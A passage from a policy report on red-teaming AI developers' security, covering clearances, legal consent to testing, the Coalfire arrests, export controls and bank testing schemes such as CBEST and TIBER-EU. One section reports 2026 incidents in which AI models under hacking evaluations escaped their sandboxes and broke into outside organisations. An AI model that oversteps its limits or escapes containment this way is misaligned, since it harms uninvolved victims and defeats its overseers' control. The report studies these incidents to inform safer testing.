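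The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, also runs CHECK, a scheme that approves companies to carry out penetration tests for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Their testers must prove their technical competence and hold at least SC clearance, because they may come across sensitive data on the systems they test. They don't receive GCHQ's tools, so a CHECK company that tests an AI developer under an ordinary commercial contract has the same means as any other firm. CHECK status means that the NCSC has assessed the company's penetration testing, but a good penetration tester isn't necessarily good at staying hidden in a network for three months.

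### Whether a developer's contract can support a clearance

A purely commercial contract with an AI developer can't justify an American clearance, because the rules require a government need. The government may well want to keep the developer's weights out of foreign hands, but that interest doesn't meet the rule until an agency adopts it as a requirement and sponsors someone to act on it. British sponsorship rules have much the same effect.

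Some developers now do classified work themselves, under the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 to put commercial models on classified systems. A developer with a facility clearance could sponsor a red-team firm to attack the classified servers that run its model, and those testers would need clearances. But their access would cover only that task. They couldn't use a secret technique they learned there on the developer's ordinary network, where the company trains its next model.

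Testing an ordinary developer requires no clearance, even though its model weights may be worth billions. People need a clearance only to see information the government has classified, and the government can generally classify only what it owns, produces or controls. The developer can set its own conditions for access. Hurel and colleagues include need to know and time-bound access among the principles they would apply to outside evaluators of AI models, and a developer could write both into a red team's contract without asking any government.

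Some clients may still prefer testers with current clearances because the government continues to check on them, although vetting is an imperfect predictor of disloyalty. But a tester who does classified work during the same period as she tests a developer's security may find it harder to keep secrets out of her commercial work than someone who left government ten years ago, because the secrets are fresh in her mind.

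### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The American government has at least once let private firms use its secrets to protect other companies, through a programme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS). It began as a Pentagon pilot for defence contractors, and in February 2013 the president ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to extend it to all 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure.

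The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) describes how agencies supplied indicators of attack, such as malicious internet addresses, domain names and email headers, some of them classified. DHS analysts reviewed the indicators and sent them over classified channels to approved service providers. The providers used them to filter their customers' traffic, for instance by quarantining an email before delivery. Customers needed no clearance because they bought only the filtering.

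Take-up was small at first. In March 2014 the customers came from only 3 of the 16 sectors, and in May 40 organisations took part. DHS had two working providers and had added none since taking over the programme. It had signed agreements with 22 more candidates, but most lacked the required security. Vetting covered a company's premises, staff and systems and could take eight months, almost three times as long as a twelve-week red-team engagement.

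The information was also less exclusive than one might expect. DHS sent out 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, or 150 to 180 a week. One provider complained that some were duplicates and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. The inspectors also found that DHS could not check whether an indicator was accurate or unique to the programme.

By 2016, according to DHS's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, the programme served American companies generally, so an AI developer based in the United States could have signed up. CISA, the agency within DHS that took over the programme, lists AT&T, Lumen and Viasat as providers in its *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021), one more than in 2014. They blocked malicious domain names, filtered email and watched traffic for signs of intrusion.

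It is unclear whether any provider still sells ECS. CISA has moved one page about it, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, to an archive of outdated material, but that page concerns a privacy assessment and may have been archived only because of its age.

ECS could serve customers without clearances because a filter can use secret information without revealing it. A red team can't keep its methods secret in the same way, because it attacks the client's own machines, where logs may record what it does, and the client is also paying for an explanation of the attack.

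### NSA accreditation of private firms

The NSA tried a different arrangement, in which it vouched for firms but did not have to share secrets with them. Hale and Lenzner, who both worked on the programme at the NSA, explained in *Introducing the National Security Cyber Assistance Program (NSCAP)* that the agency wanted a pool of qualified companies to help the owners of national security systems, the networks that handle the government's most sensitive work, when those owners lacked staff. They said the programme might later cover penetration testing.

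The NSA assessed a firm's staff qualifications, training plans, past performance, written procedures and handling of client data, according to NSA's *National Security Cyber Assistance Program (NSCAP)*. ExecutiveBiz's *NSA Accredits 7 Companies for Cyber Incident Response Services* lists CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Lockheed Martin among the first accredited firms. In September 2016, CREST (2016), a British-backed accreditation body for security companies, announced an agreement to take over the program's incident-response part. CREST hoped this would help spread such services to other government departments and commercial customers.

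NSA's *NSCAP Accredited Companies* (2019) lists 20 companies with 16 accreditations for incident response and 5 for vulnerability assessment; Booz Allen Hamilton held one of each. The list has no category for red teaming, and it states that accreditation is neither an endorsement nor an NSA approval for use. The programme now accepts no new applications for either service, under what the NSA calls a "temporary hold" while it shifts the programme towards future threats. The notice gives no end date.

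Accreditation could still help a client judge a former operator whose record is secret, which a clearance doesn't do. The NSA could watch her team attack a practice network and publish a pass or fail, giving the client some evidence of her skill without revealing anything secret. The old programme is only a partial model for this, since most of its published criteria concern plans, qualifications and procedures, which a firm could have in excellent order even if its attackers were mediocre.

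### What a scheme for private AI tests would need

Several experts want the government to share more information with AI developers. Gekker and colleagues propose giving developers classified threat intelligence and adapting personnel vetting to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. The leaders they consulted ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, suggests copying a programme that gives classified threat briefings to operators of critical infrastructure. Neither proposal would give private red teams classified information to use in their attacks, but the existing rules suggest what that would require.

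An agency would first have to declare that protecting a particular developer is a government need, then sponsor the red-team firm. For a trial, it could request a limited facility clearance, which covers one narrowly defined contract and only that agency's information. The agency would have to explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk.

The agency should also contract with the red-team firm directly. Under Part 117, a main contractor needs a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor sees classified information. If the red team were the developer's subcontractor, the developer would have to go through the clearance process just to be tested. A direct contract avoids this, though the developer still has to agree to the test.

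Intelligence would be much easier to share than tools. Suppose a classified report shows that a foreign service approaches AI engineers through fake conference invitations. Cleared testers could read the report and send similar invitations to the developer's staff. The logs would contain an ordinary phishing email, which reveals little about how the agency learned of the method. The agency would still want to approve the plan, because a very precise imitation could reveal what the Americans know to the foreign service's next victim or to the service itself. In many cases, the agency could give an unclassified summary to an uncleared team instead.

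If testers run a classified tool on the developer's network, uncleared defenders may capture a copy. The agency could accept that loss and report the flaw it exploits to the software's maker afterwards. The testers could instead use the tool on a replica of the network inside a cleared facility, which would keep it secret but leave the developer's real defenders untested. The agency could also let the client simulate the tool by granting testers the access it would have gained, but that would make the classified tool unnecessary.

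### Who could read the report

A private firm that used classified methods would also have to split its report into a full version and an unclassified one. Banerjee and Aarne expect the results of government tests to be classified, and the firm would face the same problem.

| Reader | Full report | Unclassified version |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring agency | Yes | Yes |
| Testers on the task | Yes | Yes |
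| Developer's security chief | Only if cleared, and if the agency accepts a need to know | Yes |
| Engineers who repair the flaw | Mostly no | Yes |
| Data centre's owner | Normally no | The parts about its equipment |
| Board and insurers | Normally no | If the developer shares it |

The engineers are the most troublesome case, since they have to make the repairs. AI developers employ many people from abroad, whom the American citizenship rule would generally exclude, and clearing even the American engineers could take longer than it is safe to leave the flaw unrepaired. The Congressional Research Service lists an exception that lets the head of an agency respond to an imminent threat by granting emergency access to people who would not otherwise qualify. That might help during a real theft, but a planned exercise is unlikely to count as an imminent threat.

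Part 117 allows for a separate DHS programme for critical infrastructure, with its own rules on company clearances. The Cipher Brief article proposes making AI and advanced computing a distinct critical infrastructure sector, which could make it easier to clear a few people at each developer. Those people would still have to instruct uncleared colleagues.

For the cooling controller that the operator knew how to exploit, the agency might approve a one-sentence unclassified instruction for the developer to move the controller to a separate network. The instruction could not include the reason for making this repair before the forty others on the engineers' list, so the engineers would have to trust the agency's judgment.

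## Legal permission to attack a client's systems

In a private test, only the system's owner can give a tester the right to break into it. Holding a security clearance does not give a tester that right.

### Consent in American and British law

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It punishes people who intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm analysis. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The act also covers people who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that exceeding access means entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them. A police officer who had looked up a number plate for money had not broken the act, because he was entitled to use the database.

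A red team's rules of engagement set out which of the client's systems are off limits. If they allow attacks on the training cluster but exclude the payroll server, a tester who breaks into the payroll server risks prosecution even though her client owns both. It is less clear whether she commits a crime by attacking the training cluster on a day the rules forbid, because the Court left open whether breaking a limit that exists only in a contract or policy can make access a crime.

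Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control access of that kind and no consent from anyone who does. A consent form can therefore fail to authorise a test because the person who signed it had no such right or because it covers a different kind of access. For example, permission to read a server's settings may not include permission to copy its files.

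Neither law requires a private team to get government approval. The CFAA exempts the lawfully authorised work of American intelligence agencies, but staff lose that protection when they leave.

### Research without the owner's consent

Some researchers look for flaws in systems whose owners haven't hired them. In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher's only purpose must be to test, investigate or correct a flaw, the work must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

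This policy might help a red team that strayed into a neighbouring company's server, but the department can withdraw it, state prosecutors don't have to follow it, and that company can still sue.

Britain has no equivalent. In February 2026, Ben Spencer, an opposition spokesman, proposed requiring ministers to review within 12 months whether research needs a legal defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). MPs withdrew this and a similar proposal after ministers gave assurances, according to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform. In May, the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its plans for a National Security Bill. The group called this "a genuine turning point" in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

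The UK's planned cybercrime law reform would give security researchers only a narrow legal defence, according to people briefed on the details. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, from the news site The Record, reports that the defence would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before checking that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the country's nearly 70,000 skilled security workers. Those who qualify would have to do the work personally, and the plans don't address whether an AI agent's work would count.

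The proposed defence would not cover a red team's work, because a red team has to exploit flaws and then continue the attack. It would therefore give almost no help to a team working without the owner's consent, and a team with consent doesn't need it. The bill had apparently not become law by December 2026, when the Cabinet Office promised further measures for the bill in *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*.

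### The Coalfire arrests

A client's consent may not protect testers from arrest, even when the client is a branch of government. In 2019, the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and buildings. The written rules allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking, as long as the testers did no significant damage, according to *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, a summary of a report by Ars Technica.

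The two testers gave their own account in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026), when their lawsuit over the arrest ended. They write that the client had authorised break-ins at five sites and had specifically asked for covert entry after hours. At one building, a state trooper found them, checked their authorisation and let them continue. At the Dallas County Courthouse, they found an unlocked door late at night, closed it, then got past it and set off the alarm. They waited for the police, and six officers checked their papers and told them they were free to go.

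Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and arrested them. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that he claimed that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test. The two men spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges, and the court set bail at $100,000. They say the sheriff didn't tell the magistrate that the state had hired them, and that she later attested she would probably have released them if she had known.

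Within weeks, prosecutors reduced the charges to misdemeanour trespass. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, wanted them dropped altogether, according to Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped*, and prosecutors eventually dropped them. In January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, the testers announced a settlement with the county, which is paying $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn see the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorised. But it didn't establish who had the power to consent, and Leonard still insisted that the testers had acted illegally. Iowa has since restricted security testing, and the two men say the restrictions leave weaknesses undiscovered.

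The state's courts used the building, but the county owned it and the sheriff was responsible for its security. A client that shares control of a site should get written consent from everyone who controls it. Testers also need a contact who has authority over the building and will answer the phone at night, since a sheriff may not accept a valid authorization letter. The Justice Department's later policy would not have protected the testers in this case, because burglary and trespass are state crimes.

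### Whose consent an AI developer needs

A developer that rents space in a data centre is in much the same position as the Iowa courts. It can consent to attacks on its own servers, but an intruder's best route may cross someone else's property.

| Target | What the developer can allow by itself | Whose consent is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud servers | Attacks on its own accounts and software, within the host's rules | The cloud host's, for the systems underneath |
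| Data centre | Attacks on its own machines | The landlord's, and other tenants' for their equipment |
| Chips and software | Tests on copies it has bought, subject to the licence | The supplier's, for the supplier's own network and updates |
| Employees' homes and devices | Attacks on company laptops | The employee's, and that of anyone who shares the home or device |
| Private messages | Searches of company email, if staff policies permit them | That of one or all of the people in the conversation, depending on the law |

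Large cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services publish standing permission for customers to test the security of their own accounts. The permission doesn't cover the software that separates one customer from another, which a foreign intelligence service might well attack.

Permission is harder to get for tests that target employees. The developer can authorize an attack on an engineer's work laptop, which it owns, but not on his phone, home router or front door. The engineer can consent to a test of his own phone, but then he knows about it. Other members of his household may use the router, so they may need to consent too. American federal law generally requires one participant's consent to listen to a live conversation, but California requires everyone's consent for confidential calls, so the engineer's consent isn't always enough.

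Every additional consent also means more people know about the exercise. A landlord who has just signed a form may tell its guards to be careful that month. The developer can reduce this problem by asking for consent that covers a whole year, without giving the dates of the attacks.

### Methods no client can authorise

Some methods that states use remain unlawful for a private team even if the developer consents. Bribery is a partial exception. In New York, commercial bribery means paying or offering to pay an employee to influence his work without his employer's consent, so a developer there could probably let the team offer a fake bribe to one of the developer's engineers. The developer can't authorise a bribe to a guard employed by its landlord, and nobody can authorise a bribe to a customs officer.

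Coercion is simpler, because an employer has no power to consent to blackmail or to threats against an engineer's parents.

To copy the SolarWinds intrusion in full, the team would have to put malicious code into a supplier's updates. The supplier could allow an attack on its own network, but it couldn't consent for the thousands of other customers who would install the update. The team would instead have to deliver a fake update to the developer alone.

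A state can tap a cable abroad under its own law, but a private team that did so would break the law of the country where the cable lies, which an American client can't waive.

Governments sometimes authorise private firms to attack people who haven't consented. Just Security describes an August 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered a federally controlled programme for private American firms to conduct surveillance and cyberattacks against foreign criminal groups. The programme is for targeting those groups, so it gives a red team no right to attack an AI developer's suppliers or staff.

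### Export controls on tools and staff

A team with every necessary consent can still break export law. Since March 2022, American export rules have controlled software and equipment designed to create, deliver or command "intrusion software", which is code that gets past a device's protections to extract data or change how programs run. A broad exception lets firms send these tools to most countries without a licence. It excludes Iran and North Korea, among others, and restricts sales to government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from its owner or operator.

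If a tester shows controlled source code to an Iranian engineer without a green card in a San Francisco office, the law can also treat this as an export to Iran. The firm should therefore find out who will see its tools before it demonstrates them. A written report on a flaw is usually easier to share, because the rules make allowances for disclosing vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them.

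An American firm may need an export licence to give foreign testers its own tools. A foreign firm must also follow its home country's export rules. Former operators have particular reason to be careful, because American prosecutors used both export law and hacking law against members of Project Raven.

### The Irregular incidents of 2026

In 2026, a contractor's mistake during tests of AI models led to break-ins at outside organisations that had not consented. The contractor, Irregular, had built simulated networks to measure how well the models could hack, but it misconfigured the controls meant to keep the models off the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the internet and attacked real systems. The tests measured the models' hacking ability rather than the developers' own security, but a badly run red-team exercise could harm outsiders in much the same way.

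Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they broke into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a flaw in an outside company's service, and that OpenAI's models hacked an unnamed institution's website.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the four companies' breaches as one issue and told the companies about it in late July. On 7 August, when all of them except Google had gone public, Irregular refused to tell Martin whether other clients were affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). A firm may owe its clients confidentiality, but victims who haven't noticed a break-in can't protect themselves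 until someone tells them. A red-team contract should therefore specify who will warn an affected outsider and how quickly.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed the incidents on a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later attributed them to human error and time pressure at his company, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said the repair was simple and took less than a day. That makes the failure look easy to prevent, which would help anyone suing for negligence.

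OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July was a separate case. According to Mondaq, OpenAI tested models with reduced safeguards in an environment whose only link to the outside was another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software and used it to get out. OpenAI's own choices therefore matter more here than in the Irregular cases, where a contractor had left a way out open.

### Criminal liability for a test that goes wrong

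Legal experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026) expect criminal charges over the 2026 incidents to be extremely difficult to prove, because the models acted autonomously and nothing suggests that their makers designed them to attack outsiders. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes. In 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the lawyer Ahmed Ghappour argues that an AI agent can't count as a person with intent.

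Mondaq suggests that the CFAA's provision on reckless damage could apply to a company that turns off a model's safeguards but leaves it connected to the outside. However, that provision requires intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that some person intended the break-in.

A human red team is in a different position because its members do intend to break in. If a tester mistypes an address and enters another tenant's server, her defence is that she believed she had permission. That belief should protect her under the British act, which makes access an offence only if she knows it is unauthorised, and would probably help her under the CFAA. Her initial mistake wouldn't help her if she noticed the other company's name on the files and carried on.

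### Who pays for the damage

Civil claims require less proof of intent than criminal charges. According to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* in The Indian Express, a victim who sued for negligence would have to show that the developer or its contractor failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each new incident makes similar harm easier to foresee, so a red-team firm that now runs an AI agent on a client's network without limiting which systems it can reach would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

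The courts have settled little so far. In August, an American appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's AI agents entering private customer accounts, but those agents were acting for human users. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he doesn't plan to sue OpenAI. At the end of September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considered liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability, which he opposed.

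A victim can sue several companies over one incident, and those companies can then sue one another. The parties to a red-team contract try to settle disputes between themselves in advance through indemnities, which are promises by one party to cover another's losses. The developer might indemnify the firm for damage from attacks that the rules of engagement allow, and the firm might indemnify the developer for damage from attacks that break those rules. This works only if the rules state clearly which attacks are allowed.

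Suppose a test crashes equipment that the developer shares with another tenant, and the tenant loses $20 million. The developer's contract with the testing firm limits the firm's liability to its $500,000 fee, but the tenant never signed the contract, so the limit doesn't bind it. If a court holds the firm and the developer jointly liable, and the firm can pay only the $5 million from its insurance, the tenant can try to collect the remaining $15 million from the developer.

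The insurance may pay nothing. Policies commonly exclude deliberate crimes, and an insurer could argue that attacking the landlord's equipment without the landlord's consent was one. Without that consent, the testers could be prosecuted and their firm left uninsured. An indemnity from the developer might cover the firm's losses, but it can't keep a tester out of prison, and courts may refuse to enforce a promise to pay for a crime. The firm should therefore get the landlord's consent before it starts, and show its insurer the rules of engagement.

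## Private testing under state supervision

Finance probably has the longest-running example of private teams imitating state attackers under a public authority. Britain's financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The regulator supervises, one private company studies the likely attackers and another carries out the simulated attack. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, no central bank had led anything like it before. The European Union now requires its most important financial firms to undergo similar tests. Neither scheme requires testers with an intelligence background, so both provide evidence about supervised private testing in general but little about former operators.

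### How CBEST divides the work

The Bank of England's 2024 rulebook, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, lists four participants: the regulator, a control group inside the tested firm, a threat-intelligence company and a testing company.

The regulator decides which firms to test and which of their services matter most to customers and the financial system. It can also request a test after an incident, and a firm can volunteer for one. The control group consists of the few senior people who know about the exercise, usually no more than one for each system under attack. Staff escalate serious security incidents to them, so if the defenders notice the testers, the control group can keep the exercise from turning into a real emergency. It can also halt the test at any time.

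The threat-intelligence company spends about ten weeks working out what an outsider could learn about the firm and who would plausibly attack it. It turns these findings into scenarios, and the testing company then attacks the firm's live systems for about 14 weeks. If the intelligence company finds a major flaw early, the firm may fix it at once, and the testers can later simulate the flaw so that its disclosure doesn't put them at a disadvantage. The whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average.

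The Bank of England accredits the companies, and CREST keeps the public register and examines key staff. One CREST certificate covers managing an attack without damaging live systems, and another covers simulated attack techniques.

Under CBEST, testers also answer to the regulator, not only to the client. They must tell the regulator if they suspect the client has warned its defenders, left weak systems out of the test or pressed the testers for a favourable report. The client must report testers who manipulate the results. In an ordinary contract, testers who object to a client's interference can do little except complain to the client or leave.

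The regulator can ask for every draft and final report, but the firm first removes personal data and technical details such as system names and network addresses. The regulator can therefore judge how demanding a test was without learning how to break into the bank. This would matter to an AI developer that accepts supervision but doesn't want a government to know how to reach its model weights.

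### What GCHQ and the NCSC contribute

GCHQ was more directly involved in the scheme's early years. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016), GCHQ reviewed the threat intelligence "where required" before the testers took over. It could also issue an "Internet Asset Register", presumably a list of the firm's internet-facing systems. According to the guide, firms in the critical national infrastructure might have to liaise with GCHQ, and a test's length depended partly on GCHQ's availability.

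The four participants in the 2024 guide do not include GCHQ or its cyber security arm, the NCSC. The regulator now checks whether the firm has joined the NCSC's free Early Warning Service, which alerts firms to threats to their networks, using some sources unavailable elsewhere. The NCSC also worked with the regulators on the findings in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) and added its own advice to the 2025 edition.

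In both guides, the agency provides information and a private company carries out the attack. The 2016 arrangement is particularly relevant to AI because an intelligence agency could correct an unrealistic scenario without entering the client's network, though it would still have read a detailed study of the client's weak points.

### The European rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led testing at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* explains. The European Central Bank (ECB) is the testing authority for the largest banks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and copies the method of TIBER-EU, an older framework for such tests. The euro area's central banks updated TIBER-EU to match DORA,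 according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), and a firm may follow the framework as long as it also meets the legal requirements.

The division of work resembles CBEST's. A "control team" runs the test from inside the firm, and the authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate. The regulation encourages authorities not to have these managers supervise the same firm during the test.

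| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attack phase | At least 12 weeks, on live systems |
| Scenarios | At least three, of which no more than one may depart from known threats |
| Outside testers | A manager with 5 years' experience and two testers with 2 years each; five previous assignments between them; five references |
| Threat-intelligence supplier | Always external; a manager with 5 years' experience and a colleague with 2; three previous assignments between them; three references |
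| Insurance | Professional indemnity cover that includes misconduct and negligence |
| In-house testers | A leader and two others, all employed for the preceding 12 months; outside testers for every third test |
| Reports | From the testers within 4 weeks of the end of the attack, from the defenders within 10 |
| Repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete |

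A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as in-house. The largest banks are not allowed to use in-house testers, according to the *DORA* page of the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. Other firms need approval from the authority, which must first check that they have enough resources and have avoided conflicts of interest, according to the text of the act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The 12-month rule makes it harder for a firm to hire former operators for one test and count them as staff.

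When an attack stalls, the control team can give the testers a "leg-up", such as information or access. The testers plan for this help in advance, and the control team and test managers approve any additions. For example, if the testers have spent five weeks failing to get past a bank's login page, the control team could give them an employee's account so that they can spend the remaining seven weeks testing the defences inside. From then on, the exercise is an assumed-breach test and no longer tests how hard the bank is to enter.

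If the defenders notice the attack, the control team looks for a way to continue in secret. In exceptional circumstances, when the test could not otherwise continue, testers and defenders may work together openly for a limited time. That time still counts towards the legal minimum of 12 weeks, so a test can meet the minimum with fewer than 12 weeks of covert attack.

The authority can block the hiring of testers who don't meet the criteria. The criteria include experience and references from penetration tests and red-team exercises, which could be a problem for an operator who has just left the NSA after eight years, because her work against foreign targets produced no client references. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire an outside team that doesn't meet a criterion, if it manages the added risk and records how. She could also join an experienced firm whose other testers meet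 the minimum.

### What the supervisors found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 assessments, in which testers successfully used 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The attackers they most often imitated included highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The testers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched systems, administrator accounts with too many rights, passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that hardly checked who was calling. This fits Joyce's view that state hackers can usually get into a large corporate network without a zero-day. Some firms also failed to detect data leaving their networks, which would be especially serious for an AI developer.

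The firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. Those scores don't cover overall security, but they show that a firm can rate its knowledge of attackers highly and still leave passwords in a shared folder. The regulators also warn that quick fixes often leave underlying causes in place, such as poor records of what equipment a firm owns.

These figures are weak evidence of how well the 13 firms would withstand an attack by a state. The report doesn't give the number of tests in which the attackers reached their final goal, needed a leg-up or got caught. The figure of 469 also depends on how finely each testing company divides an attack into steps, so a lower number next year wouldn't necessarily mean better defences. Regulators chose most of the firms for their importance, so the firms are a poor sample of the industry.

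### Whether tested banks suffer fewer breaches

The Bank of England says CBEST helps strengthen the sector's resilience, but its 2025 report does not compare breaches at tested and untested firms, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a critic who calls the tests "limited point in time assessments" and wants them to supplement continuous internal testing. That concern is reasonable for a network that changes every week, but it doesn't show whether tested firms have fewer breaches.

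A simple comparison of breaches reported by tested and untested firms would be misleading. Regulators test the largest firms, which probably attract more attacks, and a firm that has improved its monitoring after a test may discover intrusions it would once have missed. Tested firms could therefore report more breaches than others even if testing works well.

The EU's thresholds might offer a way around the first problem. Payment institutions normally have to undergo tests if they handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. Researchers could compare firms just above this threshold with firms just below it, which should otherwise be similar. However, there may be very few firms near the threshold, and serious breaches are rare. Suppose 2% of untested firms suffer one each year and testing halves the rate to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference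 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to observe about 100 firms in each group for 23 years.

Five AI developers would be too few for such a study. A supervisor could instead measure results of the exercises themselves, such as whether the route used in the last exercise still works or how many days the next team goes undetected. These measures would show whether defences had improved against the testers, but a developer would still have to guess how much that helped against more skilled attackers.

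### Two designs for AI

In their paper on AI integrity, Banerjee and Aarne divide security testing by skill. An attacker who tampers with a model usually breaks into the developer's infrastructure first and then corrupts the model or its training data. Few teams are good at both, so Banerjee and Aarne assign the break-in to teams from the intelligence agencies and the corruption of models to private specialists such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits.

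In finance, the private company attacks the live network and the state supervises. Banerjee and Aarne would have the state attack the network too, which is the part a wary developer would least want it to do. Their reasoning doesn't require this. They point out that machine-learning specialists may lack the methods of state hackers, while traditional red teams are good at breaking into infrastructure but know little about attacking models. A private team of former operators would also fit that last description. The paper gives good grounds for splitting the exercise in two, but it doesn't compare agency teams with private ones for the attack on infrastructure.

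The private specialists would work on replicas, because an attack on a real training run could corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then receive less in each round until the defenders could stop them. Testers in finance instead start with little access and get help when they are stuck. Starting with full access ensures a test of the inner defences and shows roughly how much access an attacker needs, while starting from outside also tests the perimeter. A test of weight theft could use either order, and it could run on the live network because the team can send out a worthless file in place of the weights.

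The agenda by Gekker and colleagues is closer to the financial model because it would have elite teams approved in advance. It would also require retests. Its two-week deadline for urgent flaws would be much stricter than the EU's financial rules, which set a deadline for the repair plan but let the firm propose when to finish each repair.

The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. They seem to have considered the specifications a cheap improvement, but less important than other measures, such as a national policy to deter theft. Irregular, which sells such tests, helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings.

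### From banks to a handful of AI developers

Much of the financial procedure would suit AI developers with little change. A control group, planned leg-ups, weekly progress reports and a duty to report interference don't depend on the client's industry. Europe's "pooled" tests, in which several financial firms that share a technology supplier undergo one exercise, could be especially useful. At least one scenario in a pooled test must include the supplier's own systems. Developers that rent from the same cloud company could arrange one test that includes it, and the company would negotiate its consent once instead of with each developer.

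It is less clear who would supervise the tests. Financial regulators already had authority over banks when they introduced them, and they can order a break-in and reject the testers. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for AI rely mainly on safety frameworks that developers write themselves. Banerjee and Aarne would give their programme to the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. A civilian body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take the Bank of England's role instead, but it would need either a new legal power or the developers' agreement, as well as staff who can tell a hard test from an easy one.

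The small number of developers also makes findings hard to anonymise. The Bank of England can publish the common weaknesses of 13 firms without revealing which firm had which. Banerjee and Aarne want to share anonymised lessons among participants, but if the pilot has two developers, each will know that any lesson it doesn't recognise came from the other.

British regulators strongly encourage firms to change testing companies between assessments, because a new team brings different methods. If five AI developers are tested every year and rotate among three approved companies, each company will have attacked all five developers after three years, compared with only one or two without rotation. Rotation improves the tests but gives more companies knowledge of how to reach each developer's weights.

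Five 14-week tests a year would also provide too little work to support a separate group of testers. They add up to 70 weeks, less than two full-time teams could do. The approved companies would need other clients, perhaps including banks.

The threat-led method may suit AI developers less well than banks. The Bank of England's guide tells the intelligence company to concentrate on probable attacks rather than merely possible ones, using evidence of real attackers. Banks have suffered many attacks that investigators could study. But if most state attacks never become public, as RAND's experts believed, a developer that followed this advice would mainly test its defenses against the methods of attackers who got caught. A developer worried about OC5 may want to reverse the European ratio and base only one scenario on documented attacks. An agency could also review the scenarios, as GCHQ did,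 and reject those that underestimate a foreign service, although it might not be free to explain why.

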